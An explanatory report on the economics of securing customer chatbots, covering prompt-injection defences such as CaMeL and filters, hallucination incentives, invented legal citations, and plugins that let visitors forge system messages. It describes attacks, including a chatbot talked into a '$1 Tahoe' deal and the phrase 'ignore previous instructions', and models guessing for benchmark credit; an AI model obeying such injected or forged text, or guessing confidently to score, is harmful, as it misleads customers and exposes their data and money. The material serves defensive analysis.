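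CaMeL seems to reduce task success less with better models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that it lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. They used a different set of professional tasks and ran CaMeL without any policies, so these figures leave out whatever the policies would have blocked.

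Leaving the policies out isn't safe in practice. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that, with policy checks off, 138 of 141 attacks of one type got through on one model. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but lost much of its usefulness. In the tests with planted false data, CaMeL's normal policies let through 23.1% of attacks. Stricter policies let through none, but a complete set of them is much harder to write for a real business.

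Some gaps remain even with good policies. If a user asks an agent to read a file and do exactly what it says, the file's author can direct the agent with the user's permission. Agents that call other agents create another gap. Peters-Gill and colleagues protected each agent separately with CaMeL and found that one agent could include untrusted text in its request to another, which then treated the text as a trusted instruction. Such attacks succeeded only 0.2% of the time, and a revised design that keeps trusted and untrusted text separate stopped all of them in the tests.

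CaMeL's most important limit for a public chatbot is probably its assumption that the user is trustworthy. That makes sense for a personal assistant, but a shop's chatbot takes requests from anyone who visits the site. CaMeL could stop instructions planted in a review from directing the chatbot, but it wouldn't stop a customer from asking directly for somebody else's order. The shop needs ordinary access controls for that.

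Installing CaMeL also takes substantial engineering. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends it for firms that can't retrain a model, since it works from outside the model. But someone has to run the interpreter, describe in advance exactly what each tool returns, and write the policies. A bank could do this, but a shop that uses a plugin would have to wait for its vendor.

### What there is to spread

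A firm's developers can finish the job of removing SQL injection by finding every query, parameterising it and having somebody check the code. Prompt injection has no equivalent fix. Different companies are responsible for the useful measures, and a deployer may have to combine several of them.

A firm also can't confirm by testing that its defence is complete. Nasr and colleagues point out that passing a test shows only that the test failed to break the defence. They broke 12 defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original reports. This makes it hard to choose protection sensibly, because a vendor can advertise a better number for a weak product on an easy test than a competitor can for a good product on a hard one. A manager who waits for clearer evidence isn't being unreasonable, but the chatbot is exposed in the meantime.

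The deployer also has to keep paying for testing and maintenance, with no known end date, because a filter that worked last year may fail against this year's attacks. By contrast, a parameterised query written in 2004 still prevents SQL injection.

One reply is that limiting permissions has none of these problems. Administrators have given database accounts read-only access for decades, and OWASP recommends it even for firms that have parameterised their queries. This approach works with any model and doesn't depend on new research. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) describes work by 11 authors from organisations including IBM, Google and Microsoft, who set out several ways to restrict agents and accept that such agents can't do everything a user might ask.

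This reply is largely right about harm done through tools. A firm that lets a chatbot issue unlimited refunds can't blame the lack of a complete fix, because an ordinary cap would have limited the damage. The reply is weaker when the harm comes from what the chatbot tells people, or when the risky power is the one the firm wants to sell. Even then, a firm can usually limit what the chatbot does without dropping the feature. Bunq could let its assistant move money only between a customer's own accounts, which would still allow the €50 transfer to savings but let a thief steal little.

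## Why deployed chatbots still make things up

A shop's chatbot can promise a refund that the shop doesn't give, even if the chatbot has no tools and no one is attacking it. This happens partly because of how model providers train and test their models, and partly because of what deployers choose to measure.

### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examines the stages of a model's training to find where false statements come from. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. It soon gets spelling and grammar right almost every time because they follow patterns, but no pattern in other people's birthdays would let anyone work out a stranger's.

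Kalai and colleagues use a sorting task in their proof. The sorter gets equal numbers of true statements and random false ones, and has to label each as true or false. Any language model can do this if we count a statement as "true" whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. The researchers show that a model whose probabilities fit its training text will produce false statements at a rate at least roughly twice its error rate on the sorting task. Where there is no pattern to learn, sorting is close to tossing a coin, so false statements are common.

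"Why Language Models Hallucinate" estimates that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. The number of facts that appear once is a guide to how many never appear at all. Models rarely get the capital of a country wrong, because every capital appears many times. A shoe shop's returns policy is more like a stranger's birthday. It may be on a single web page, and the shop may have changed it since the provider trained the model.

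This account fits published works less well. Books and articles are mentioned often, yet chatbots are notorious for inventing references. In a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest that a neural network is a worse place to store titles than a database.

None of this makes hallucination inevitable, since a model can decline to answer. Providers could teach it to do so in the later stages of training, but the usual tests discourage that. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average than declining. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly every question on one factual test and got more than three-quarters wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy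 than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is partly indirect. The two papers show that the scoring rewards guessing, but they don't measure how far providers train towards the scores. GPT-5-mini suggests that a provider can build a more cautious model and accept a slightly worse score.

### When a chatbot should answer

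Suppose a right answer is worth b, a wrong one is worth −c, and saying "I don't know" is worth zero. If the chatbot's chance of being right is p, answering is worth p × b − (1 − p) × c on average. Answering is therefore better than saying "I don't know" only when p is greater than c/(b + c).

If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one costs 9, the threshold is 9/10. The chatbot should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. But the firm may bear only a third of the harm, with customers bearing the rest. For the firm, c is then 3, and the threshold drops to 75%. (The 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2 for that threshold, which is a slip. Its own formula gives 3.)

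When the chatbot's chance of being right is between 75% and 90%, the firm gains from answers that do more harm than good. Suppose the chatbot answers 1,000 questions with an 80% chance of being right on each, and gets 800 right and 200 wrong. The firm gains 800 from the right answers and loses 600 from the wrong ones, a net gain of 200. The firm and its customers together gain 800 and lose 1,800, a net loss of 1,000.

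The gap depends on the firm getting a larger share of the benefit than of the harm. If it got only a third of each, its threshold would go back to 90%. Silence can also cost the firm money, because a member of staff may have to take over. If that costs the firm 1, the firm is better off if the chatbot answers whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right.

The rule applies to each question separately. A chatbot that is right 90% of the time overall may be nearly always right about opening hours but right only slightly more than half the time about customs charges. In that case, it should decline questions about customs charges.

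### What support teams count

Many support teams judge a chatbot by the share of conversations it closes without a human. This rewards guessing even more than the benchmarks do. A wrong answer scores zero on a benchmark, but this measure counts it as a full success if the customer believes it and leaves. The chatbot scores nothing for admitting it doesn't know and passing the customer to a person, so a team that aims only at this number should want it to answer everything. Bunq's figure of over 80% of support tickets handled automatically doesn't measure how many of the answers were right.

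Call centres had this problem before chatbots. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada found in *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025) that 45% of a tax agent's performance score depended on call times and keeping to schedule, while 9% depended on accurate and complete answers. Auditors made 167 calls with general questions between February and May 2025, and agents answered the questions about individual taxes correctly only 17% of the time. In the 2024–25 financial year, the agency sent 8.6 million calls to automated menus without giving callers the option of speaking to an agent. Many of those calls would count as successes if success meant closing a conversation without a human.

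These are human agents, and the audit doesn't prove that the scoring caused their mistakes. It does show that a large organisation can miss a serious accuracy problem, since the agency's own reviews had rated accuracy and call quality above 87%. It also shows that handing a question to a person isn't always safe.

### Getting a chatbot to decline

A deployer can ask for caution in the system prompt, but that has only a limited effect. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for the birthday of one of the researchers and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

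The 2026 paper reports a larger test of four leading models of the time on 4,326 obscure factual questions. In one part, the researchers told each model how the scoring worked, and the models declined more often as the penalty for errors rose. But with a penalty of 3 or 9, all four still lost more on wrong answers than they gained on right ones, so they would have scored better by declining every question.

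A second approach worked better. The model answered each question twice, without seeing its first answer the second time, then judged whether the two agreed and declined to answer if they didn't. The table shows the results when penalties weren't mentioned. The figures for wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right, alone | Wrong, alone | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
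|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check cut wrong answers by a third to two-thirds, but every model also lost some right answers, so a firm that looks only at accuracy would reject it. For a firm with c = 3, the check turns Gemini 3 Pro's loss of 0.13 per question into a gain of 0.34. At the full cost of c = 9, even the checked version loses 0.20 per question. The trade-off probably still applies to a shop's chatbot, but the error rates don't, because newer models have replaced these four and a shop's customers ask easier questions.

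The check misses any mistake the model makes twice. Confidence scores can miss mistakes too. *CalibraRL* (2026), a study of models that answer from retrieved documents, found an average gap of about 32 percentage points between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Many wrong answers scored above 80%, so a filter that blocks answers below 75% would let them through. The model also seemed to decline some questions it could usually answer correctly.

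Better training can help. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for saying "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without badly hurting performance, especially in larger models. A firm that rents a model has to wait for its provider to train it this way.

### Answering from documents

Retrieval is the obvious remedy for facts the model never learned, and Kalai and colleagues accept that it reduces hallucination. But they add that a model trained to guess will still guess when the search finds nothing useful.

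It can also fail when the search finds something. A question about worn boots may bring up the page on faulty goods, or the policy for another country. The right page may also be out of date. In that case the model can copy the page accurately and still tell the customer something false. A better model won't prevent this, so somebody at the shop has to delete the old page. New York City's chatbot for business owners drew on the city's web pages and still gave advice that contradicted city law.

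Legal research tools should have an advantage in accuracy, because they search well-kept libraries of court decisions. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such tools. The products have probably improved since, and legal questions are harder than most questions a shop has to answer. Still, buyers had reason to expect better from specialist products. Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, reviewed the vendors' marketing and found that most had overclaimed about hallucinations and eventually backtracked, at least implicitly, according to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026).

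Deployers often add citations so that customers can check an answer against its source. This helps only if customers open the link, and a customer who wanted to read the policy page would probably have gone there first. Air Canada's chatbot linked to the airline's page on bereavement fares while telling a passenger the opposite of what was on it. Ordinary software can confirm that a cited page exists, but it is much harder to check whether the page supports the answer.

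### Fixed answers and human review

For questions about policy, a firm can have its staff write answers in advance, which the software returns word for word instead of generating its own. The software can't make up a rule this way, but it can still return the wrong answer, answers can go out of date, and customers will ask questions that nobody foresaw.

Auditors asked the Canada Revenue Agency's chatbot, Charlie, six tax questions, and it got two right. Publicly available AI tools got five right. Charlie was a rule-based system at the time, as CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025) explains, so its errors were failures of scripting, not hallucination. Six questions are far too few for a reliable comparison, but the results suggest that a firm can replace invented answers with unhelpful ones and be no better off.

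The agency later moved Charlie to generative AI. Particle.news' *Auditor General Rebukes CRA's $18 Million 'Charlie' Chatbot for Inaccurate Answers* reports that the new version scored about 90% in tests before release, but that nobody has verified its accuracy with real users. Users tend to ask vaguer questions than testers do, so I expect its accuracy with them to be lower.

Human review of every reply would defeat the purpose of a chatbot, so firms usually check a sample afterwards. The tax agency did this for its telephone agents, reviewing more than 132,000 calls in 2024–25. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada then rechecked a sample of those reviews. The agency had rated every business-tax call in the sample accurate and complete, but the auditors judged 90% of them accurate and only 50% complete. In one review, the evaluator had assessed a single answer, marked the call accurate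 and missed the wrong answers in the rest of it. When a reviewer did catch an error, the auditors found that nobody had corrected what the caller had been told.

Reviewers can also assume the software has done the checking. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* describes a lawyer for the insurer State Farm who used a legal AI platform. She believed it was connected to her firm's legal database and checked its own citations. She was mistaken, and nonexistent authorities appeared in eight court filings.

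### Invented cases in court

Court filings can show whether publicity changes behaviour, because judges record what went wrong and often name the person responsible. The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York personal injury claim against an airline. Charlotin records in his public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, that the claimant's lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the judge and the other side challenged these decisions, the lawyers at first defended them and submitted copies, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

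The story went around the world. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) recalls suspecting that it would "inoculate" many lawyers against the same mistake, and calls that assumption naive. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) reports at least 25 cases in England and Wales this year involving undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools.

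The total can grow even if people make the mistake less often. If people use AI for twice as many filings and the number with invented citations rises by half, the rate per AI-assisted filing has fallen by a quarter. Use has grown. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, law students working at firms, used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Publicity may also raise the count, because judges and opposing lawyers now know to look for fake cases, though nobody knows how many they miss.

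The quarterly count fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter, but the autumn figures will probably rise because many rulings evidently entered the database weeks or months late. Charlotin's site listed 1,455 cases on 17 May. If the quarterly figures go by the date of the ruling, cases from before April now number 1,406. That would leave only 49 for the first half of the second quarter, which has since reached 435.

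Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline, and he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. He sells a program that checks references, so he would gain more by calling the problem serious. If he is right about the cause, users may be safer even though they are no more careful than before.

The totals are also a poor measure of what lawyers have learned, because most of the cases involve people representing themselves, who may never have heard of *Mata*. Some users may not even realise they are relying on a chatbot. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report that a senior crown prosecutor cited an imaginary case, which apparently came from an AI response during a web search.

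Knowing about the problem doesn't always prevent it either. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware ruling of 13 November 2026 against a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. The firm had a written policy and had trained over 200 staff. After learning that quotations in his brief didn't exist, the lawyer filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

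A procedural rule might do more than another warning. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) lists Shay Elbaum's proposal to require anyone who cites an unpublished case to attach a copy. That would make most people look for the case before filing, although the lawyers in *Mata* supplied copies of cases that didn't exist. The newsletter also lists Oliver Roberts's proposal that US courts report all AI-related sanctions to a central office. This would give a more complete count, but to calculate a rate we would still need to know how many filings people wrote with AI.

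## What mitigation costs a deployer, and what failure costs it

A firm can know about a weakness in its chatbot, be able to reduce it, and still lose money by doing so. Suppose a mitigation costs C a year and lowers the yearly chance of an incident by Δp. An incident would do total harm L, counting everybody it hurts, and the firm itself would bear a share s of that harm. A firm that looks only after itself adopts the mitigation when

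s × Δp × L > C

In an invented example, an incident would do £100,000 of harm, and a mitigation costing £2,000 a year would cut the annual chance of one from 8% to 3%. The mitigation would prevent £5,000 of expected harm a year, more than twice its cost. But if the firm bears only 20% of the harm, the mitigation would reduce its own expected losses by only £1,000, so it declines. The firm would have to bear more than 40% of the harm for the mitigation to save it money. If 100 such firms declined, they would avoid £200,000 a year in mitigation costs and take on £100,000 in extra expected losses, while everyone else would take on £400,000.

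Some mitigations reduce L instead of the chance of an incident. A cap on refunds, for example, saves the firm s × p × the fall in L. False answers happen many times a year, so the firm should instead multiply the number of errors avoided by the harm each one does. Few managers will write this down, but one who decides that a filter "isn't worth it" is guessing at the same quantities.

### The price of a filter

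Filters are cheap. The price page for Amazon Bedrock, the service through which Amazon's cloud business (AWS) rents out models, includes an example of a customer support chatbot that gets 1,000 questions an hour. AWS charges for each unit of up to 1,000 characters, so a typical question counts as one unit and a typical reply as two. The chatbot uses two filters, one for harmful content and one for topics the firm has banned, and each costs $0.15 per 1,000 units. The bill is $0.90 an hour, or less than a tenth of a cent per question. At that rate, a shop that gets 1,000 questions a month would pay about $11 a year.

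AWS cut its prices by 80% for content filters and 85% for banned topics in December 2024 (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%*, 2024). At the old prices, filtering the chatbot in the example would have cost $5.25 an hour.

The same product can also detect and block prompt attacks, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025). The example covers only the question and the reply, so a shop that also wanted to screen retrieved pages for planted instructions would pay somewhat more. *Amazon Bedrock pricing*, AWS's price list for its European cloud, lists a hallucination check at about €0.17 per 1,000 units. The check compares the reply with the retrieved text, and AWS bills for both. With 5,000 characters of retrieved text, the shop would pay less than €15 a year.

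Other suppliers offer small free allowances. Google Cloud's *Model Armor* is free for the first 2 million tokens a month and then costs $0.10 per million. Microsoft's *Content Safety* includes 5,000 free text records a month for its injection and hallucination checks. Microsoft stops the free service when a customer reaches the limit, so the deployer has to decide beforehand whether the chatbot should also stop or continue without the checks.

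A filter also adds a delay. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, timed 33 systems, including purpose-built filters and general language models prompted to judge the text. Almost all the filters took less than half a second, and almost all the general models took longer. The two best at detecting prompt injection, Lakera Guard and PIGuard, each took about 0.2 seconds. Customers would hardly notice one such delay, but checking the results of five tool calls would add a full second. *Evaluating the efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* (2025) reports that another product, LLM Guard, had about ten times the delay of Lakera Guard.

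So the fee can't explain the £2,000 in the example. Most of that would have to be staff time, which list prices don't include. Somebody has to choose the filter, connect it, test it on the shop's own questions and keep checking what it blocks. At an assumed £400 a day, £2,000 pays for five days of a developer's work. A shop without a developer would have to hire one or wait for its plugin vendor to do the work.

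### False alarms and lost functions

A filter costs the firm more when it blocks real customers. Counting false alarms requires text that is certain to be harmless. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, produced such text by running the correct sequence of tool calls for each task in two test sets, with no attacker or language model involved. Liu then ran 15 filters on the results, so every alarm was false.

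One set of tasks, τ-bench, imitates customer service at a retailer and an airline. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 filter raised no false alarms on its 675 tasks, while ProtectAI v2 raised at least one in 80% of them and would have stopped the chatbot from finishing those tasks. In the other set, AgentDojo, PIGuard gave the message "Password updated." the highest possible score for an attack. A customer whose chatbot used that filter could not have finished an ordinary request.

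Waibl and colleagues found that PIGuard raised false alarms on 0.3% of harmless prompts, while Liu found that it did so on 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless tool results. These figures are compatible because the first test used prompts of the kind people type, and the second used the records, lists and short confirmations that programs return. A shop that relied on the first figure when connecting its chatbot to an order system could get far more false alarms than it expected.

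Researchers disagree about how many false alarms a firm should tolerate. *PromptShield* (2025) describes a filter that wrongly blocked 3% of harmless use and suggests that no model provider would be keen to deploy it. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that a defence with several layers wrongly flagged 5.7% of harmless retrievals, and describes this rate as acceptable for most applications.

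A rough calculation suggests that the stricter view is right for a small shop. Suppose the shop gets 12,000 questions a year and each false alarm sends the customer to an employee, which costs £3. If the filter wrongly blocks 5.7% of questions, the shop pays £2,052 a year for 684 unnecessary handovers. That is more than the whole cost of the mitigation in the first example, and far more than the filter's fee. If the filter wrongly blocks 1%, the handovers cost £360. But even at that rate, if only one question in 10,000 is an attack, the employee will see about 100 false alarms for every real one and may well stop taking the alarms seriously.

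Stronger protections can make a chatbot less useful. CaMeL, which keeps untrusted text away from the model choosing the actions, left about half or more of AgentDojo's tasks unfinished in several tests. The effect of narrower permissions is easier to predict, since the firm knows which feature it is giving up. If Bunq had stopped its assistant from reading transaction descriptions, nobody could have hijacked it through one, but the assistant would have been worse at finding a customer's restaurant bill. The profit that a firm expected from a lost feature belongs in C, and may be the largest part of it for a firm that launched its chatbot for that feature.

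### How often attackers try

A mitigation can't lower the chance of an incident below zero, so if attacks are rare, the reduction in that chance (Δp) is small however good the mitigation is.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang et al., 2026) measured how many web pages contain prompt injections. It searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for almost 4,000 typical phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". Removing tutorials and news articles about the subject from the matches left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. The true number is higher, because the search could miss unusual wording, other languages and pages behind a login.

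Most of these injections pose little threat to a shop's chatbot. Website operators had put 81% of them on their own sites, and a shop has no reason to attack its own chatbot. Text posted by visitors, the nearest equivalent to a stranger's product review, accounted for 220 injections on 127 pages. Another 2,124 were in material such as job advertisements and marketplace listings. Khodayari and colleagues also searched two other sources, which brought the total to 15,387 injections, of which only 13 were attempts to steal data. Many of the rest were instructions for AI systems to produce nonsense, or attempts to keep them from copying the site.

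Few of the injections worked. The researchers chose 100 and had 13 models summarise the pages containing them. Small models followed the injected instructions up to 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text, while commercial models did so 0.6% of the time across all formats. Plain text was the riskiest format because it removes the signs that an instruction was hidden from human readers. A plugin that stores only the words of a shop's pages would give the model this format.

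Attacks may be increasing. Google scanned several versions of the same archive and reported on its security blog that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. If that rate continued for a year, the number would triple. However, Google didn't publish the starting number, and most of what it found came from people running experiments or playing pranks. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, partly because capable AI systems are more valuable targets and attackers can now automate their work.

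These counts don't measure the chance of an attack on a particular chatbot. A web archive doesn't contain what customers type into a chat window, or the payment descriptions that Vissers and Van hamme used against Bunq. A DSIT survey found that 3% of UK businesses had suffered any cyber crime other than phishing in the previous 12 months. Many of those businesses had no chatbot, but the figure suggests that the five-point fall in the first example is larger than an ordinary firm could expect.

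A firm doesn't have to estimate the chance that its chatbot will give false answers, because a busy chatbot will almost certainly give some. If a hallucination check costs €15 a year and each false answer costs the firm €10, the check pays for itself once it has stopped two false answers in a year. The firm would then mainly have to consider the staff time the check takes and the good answers it blocks.

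### What an incident costs the firm

DSIT also asked businesses that had suffered a breach or attack what the most disruptive one had cost them. The median answer was £0, and three-quarters put the cost at £200 or less. The 95th percentile was £4,000 overall, and it was £10,000 for medium and large businesses.

These answers are each business's estimate of its own loss, so they correspond to s × L and leave out the harm to customers. A manager who took the £4,000 figure as a bad case and expected a mitigation to lower the yearly chance of an incident by five percentage points would value it at £200 a year. A mitigation costing £2,000 would have to lower that chance by 50 points to justify the spending.

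The survey is a poor guide to the cost of chatbot failures, though. It covers all kinds of breaches, and 69% of the affected businesses and charities named phishing as the most disruptive. Many phishing emails presumably cost nothing because an employee deletes them. The survey also misses some chatbot failures, since a false answer about refunds isn't a breach and firms can't report prompt injections they don't notice.

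Percentiles also don't reflect rare disasters. If one incident in a thousand cost £5 million, it would add £5,000 to the average cost without changing the median or the 95th percentile. Δp × L depends on the average, and DSIT warns that its figures don't always fully reflect extreme costs.

One of the best-known chatbot failures seems to have cost the firm very little. In December 2023 Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California car dealership, had a chatbot that the tech company Fullpath had built on ChatGPT. Landymore's *Car Dealership Disturbed When Its AI Is Caught Offering Chevys for $1* describes how Chris White, a software engineer, noticed the ChatGPT label and got the chatbot to write computer code. His screenshots went viral and other people joined in, one of whom got the chatbot to accept $1 for a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe and call this "a legally binding offer".

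Landymore presumes that no dealer was harmed and writes that the offer was not binding, but cites no court ruling. There is no report of anyone getting the car. According to Landymore, Fullpath shut down the chatbot on the dealership's site, while Motor1's *We Tried To Buy A $1 Ford Bronco From AI Chatbots* attributes the removal to the dealership. The dealership lost a chatbot and perhaps some enquiries, and got a lot of publicity.

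Fullpath had more at stake because it supplied hundreds of dealerships. Its chief executive, Aharon Horwitz, wrote in *What Really Happened When Fullpath's ChatGPT Chatbot Went Viral* (2023) that the product handled thousands of chats a day and had increased sales and service enquiries. He told Business Insider that most of the pranksters had failed, some after hours of trying, and that the chatbot had revealed nothing confidential about the dealership (*A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site*, 2023).

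A vendor like Fullpath can also spread the cost of a mitigation over all its customers. If the work costs £2,000 and protects 200 dealerships, each one's share is £10. The dealership in the first example, which would save £1,000 a year, should refuse to do the work alone but be willing to pay its share of a joint fix.

### Security that buyers cannot see

A dealership would pay that £10 only if it believed the fix worked, and the seller knows more about that than the dealership does. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), using the example of used cars.

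The same reasoning can apply to filters. Suppose half the filters on sale are good and worth £1,000 a year to a shop, and half are bad and worth £200. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average, £600. If a good filter costs £800 to make and support, its maker stops selling it. Buyers then learn to expect a bad filter and offer only £200. Both sides would have gained from trading a good filter at any price between £800 and £1,000, but the buyer can't safely offer that much. Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge, applied Akerlof's argument to security products in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001). He argued that when buyers know less than sellers, there is downward pressure on both price and quality.

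Liu found that public test scores can mislead. The table shows the share of injections that each of five filters caught when Liu set it to wrongly flag 1% of harmless text. BIPIA is a public test built from emails, tables and programming questions.

| Filter | BIPIA | AgentDojo | Retail and airline tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100% |
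| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% |

A firm that chose a filter by its BIPIA score would pick PIGuard, which did worst of the five on AgentDojo. PIGuard's makers had trained it on 1,116 complete BIPIA examples, so its training data closely resembled the test. Horizon-Labs, which came first on both sets of agent tasks, had been trained on text resembling what agents read. Liu could learn this because the makers of both filters had published enough about their training data. *Evaluating the efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* criticizes commercial vendors' lack of transparency, and Waibl and colleagues note that one rival ranking comes from a vendor whose own products top most of its categories.

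The used-car comparison is imperfect because a car dealer usually knows which cars are bad, while the maker of a filter may not know how well it will do against next year's attacks. Some good filters are also free to download, so a shop with poor protection may have chosen badly rather than refused to pay for something better.

Buyers find out about false alarms because customers complain, but they don't find out about an attack that gets through quietly. A filter that never flagged anything would seem perfect until somebody noticed the damage, so firms may favour filters that are too lenient. They can check for false alarms before buying by running a filter on their own past conversations and tool results. Liu also found that filters with many false alarms on one of two sets of agent tasks tended to have many on the other.

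A shop's own customers have even less information. They can't see whether its chatbot has a filter or how good the filter is, so they are unlikely to choose a shop on that basis. The shop therefore can't expect protection to bring in sales or justify a higher price.

### When waiting is reasonable

A firm whose chatbot only gives opening hours can reasonably put off buying protection. If an incident would do £500 of harm in total, lowering its annual chance by five percentage points is worth £25 a year. Spending £2,000 to do so would be a waste even if the firm bore all the harm itself. The firm may also pay less by waiting, since AWS's price cut shows how quickly filters can become cheaper.

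But waiting can be good for a firm and bad for everyone else. With the costs and probabilities in the first example, the mitigation is worth buying for society once L exceeds £40,000. The firm bears only 20% of the harm, so it buys the mitigation only once L exceeds £200,000. Between those figures, the firm saves money by waiting, at other people's expense. Liability rules can narrow this range by raising s. If the firm had to bear half the harm, it would buy the mitigation once L exceeded £80,000.

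Firms may also misjudge which chatbots are low-stakes. A hijacked chatbot that can show links can send a customer to a fake login page. She may lose her savings, but a manager who considers only the firm's loss of a customer could easily call the risk small. The case for putting off a filter also doesn't apply to measures that cost almost nothing, such as disconnecting a tool that nobody uses.

### How tools change the sum

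Giving a chatbot tools makes it more attractive to attack and increases the damage an attack can do. In the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found, attempts to steal data or run commands mainly targeted customer support agents. Such agents often have access to customer records or payment systems, so even a few attacks could do serious harm. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that researchers at the security company Forcepoint also found that the impact grows with the AI's privileges.

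Suppose a shop lets its chatbot issue refunds without a limit, and an attacker could take £50,000 before anyone noticed. The shop would bear the whole loss, so lowering the yearly chance of such an attack by five percentage points would save it an average of £2,500 a year. A mitigation that did this for £2,000 would be worth buying. But a developer would probably need only a morning to limit refunds to £500 a day. If an employee also checked the refunds every evening, an attacker could take £500 at most, and the £2,000 mitigation would save only £25 a year. The shop should set the limit first and may not need anything else.

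The same £2,000 mitigation would not be worth the money to the shop for a tool that looks up names, addresses and orders. If a leak would do £50,000 of harm and the shop would bear 20% of it, the mitigation would save the shop £500. A self-interested shop would therefore protect its refunds but not its customers' addresses, even though an attack on either would do the same amount of harm.

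## How default settings and copied templates spread weaknesses

The calculations above assume that a firm decides which protections to buy, but a shop owner who installs a chatbot plugin usually decides very little. The plugin company has already chosen where to store the conversation, which parts of the website the chatbot reads and what a typical system prompt looks like. An owner who accepts these defaults also accepts their weaknesses, and a popular plugin can spread the same weakness to thousands of websites.

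Kaya and colleagues installed each of 17 plugins on a test website, watched what it sent over the network, and then searched Common Crawl for sites that used it. Some of these sites belonged to local governments, universities and international airports, but only 7.5% of the 10,417 found in August 2024 were among the million most popular. The study left out larger services such as Zendesk and Intercom, which the researchers considered less prone to these problems, so its findings apply mainly to small organisations.

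The true number of sites is probably higher. Robinson's *Taking over AI chatbots* reports 70,000 active installations of a single WordPress plugin, AI Engine. But AI Engine has other uses too, so many of those sites may not show visitors a chatbot.

### Forged conversations

Eight of the 17 plugins, used on about 8,000 of the August sites, have the visitor's browser send back some or all of the earlier conversation with each new message. None of the eight checked whether the visitor had changed it.

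Suppose a shop uses the system prompt to limit its chatbot to discussing shoes. If a visitor types that the shop has dropped this rule, the message is labeled as the user's, and the provider has trained the model to put the shop's instructions first. But a visitor with modest technical skill can edit the conversation before the browser sends it and add a message with the shop's label. The model then receives two sets of instructions of equal rank and cannot reliably distinguish the visitor's from the shop's.

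Kaya and colleagues attribute this to a gap in training. Providers train models to refuse users who try to override the developer, but the training examples don't include user messages that carry the developer's label. By changing one word in the label, an attacker can make an instruction the model would have refused look like one from the developer, which the model has learned to follow.

Seven of the eight plugins let a visitor forge messages from both the shop and the chatbot. The eighth let visitors forge only chatbot messages, which can make it look as if the chatbot has already agreed to something. Models from Anthropic and Google accept only one message from the shop, at the top of the conversation. Trying to add another usually causes an error, but forged chatbot messages still get through.

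None of the eight plugins' dashboards showed the forged messages, so an owner who checked would have seen nothing wrong. Security researchers also missed the unchecked history for nearly two years, even though people were clearly examining the code of the two most popular WordPress plugins in the study. Each had collected more than ten public reports of ordinary web vulnerabilities, such as SQL injection.

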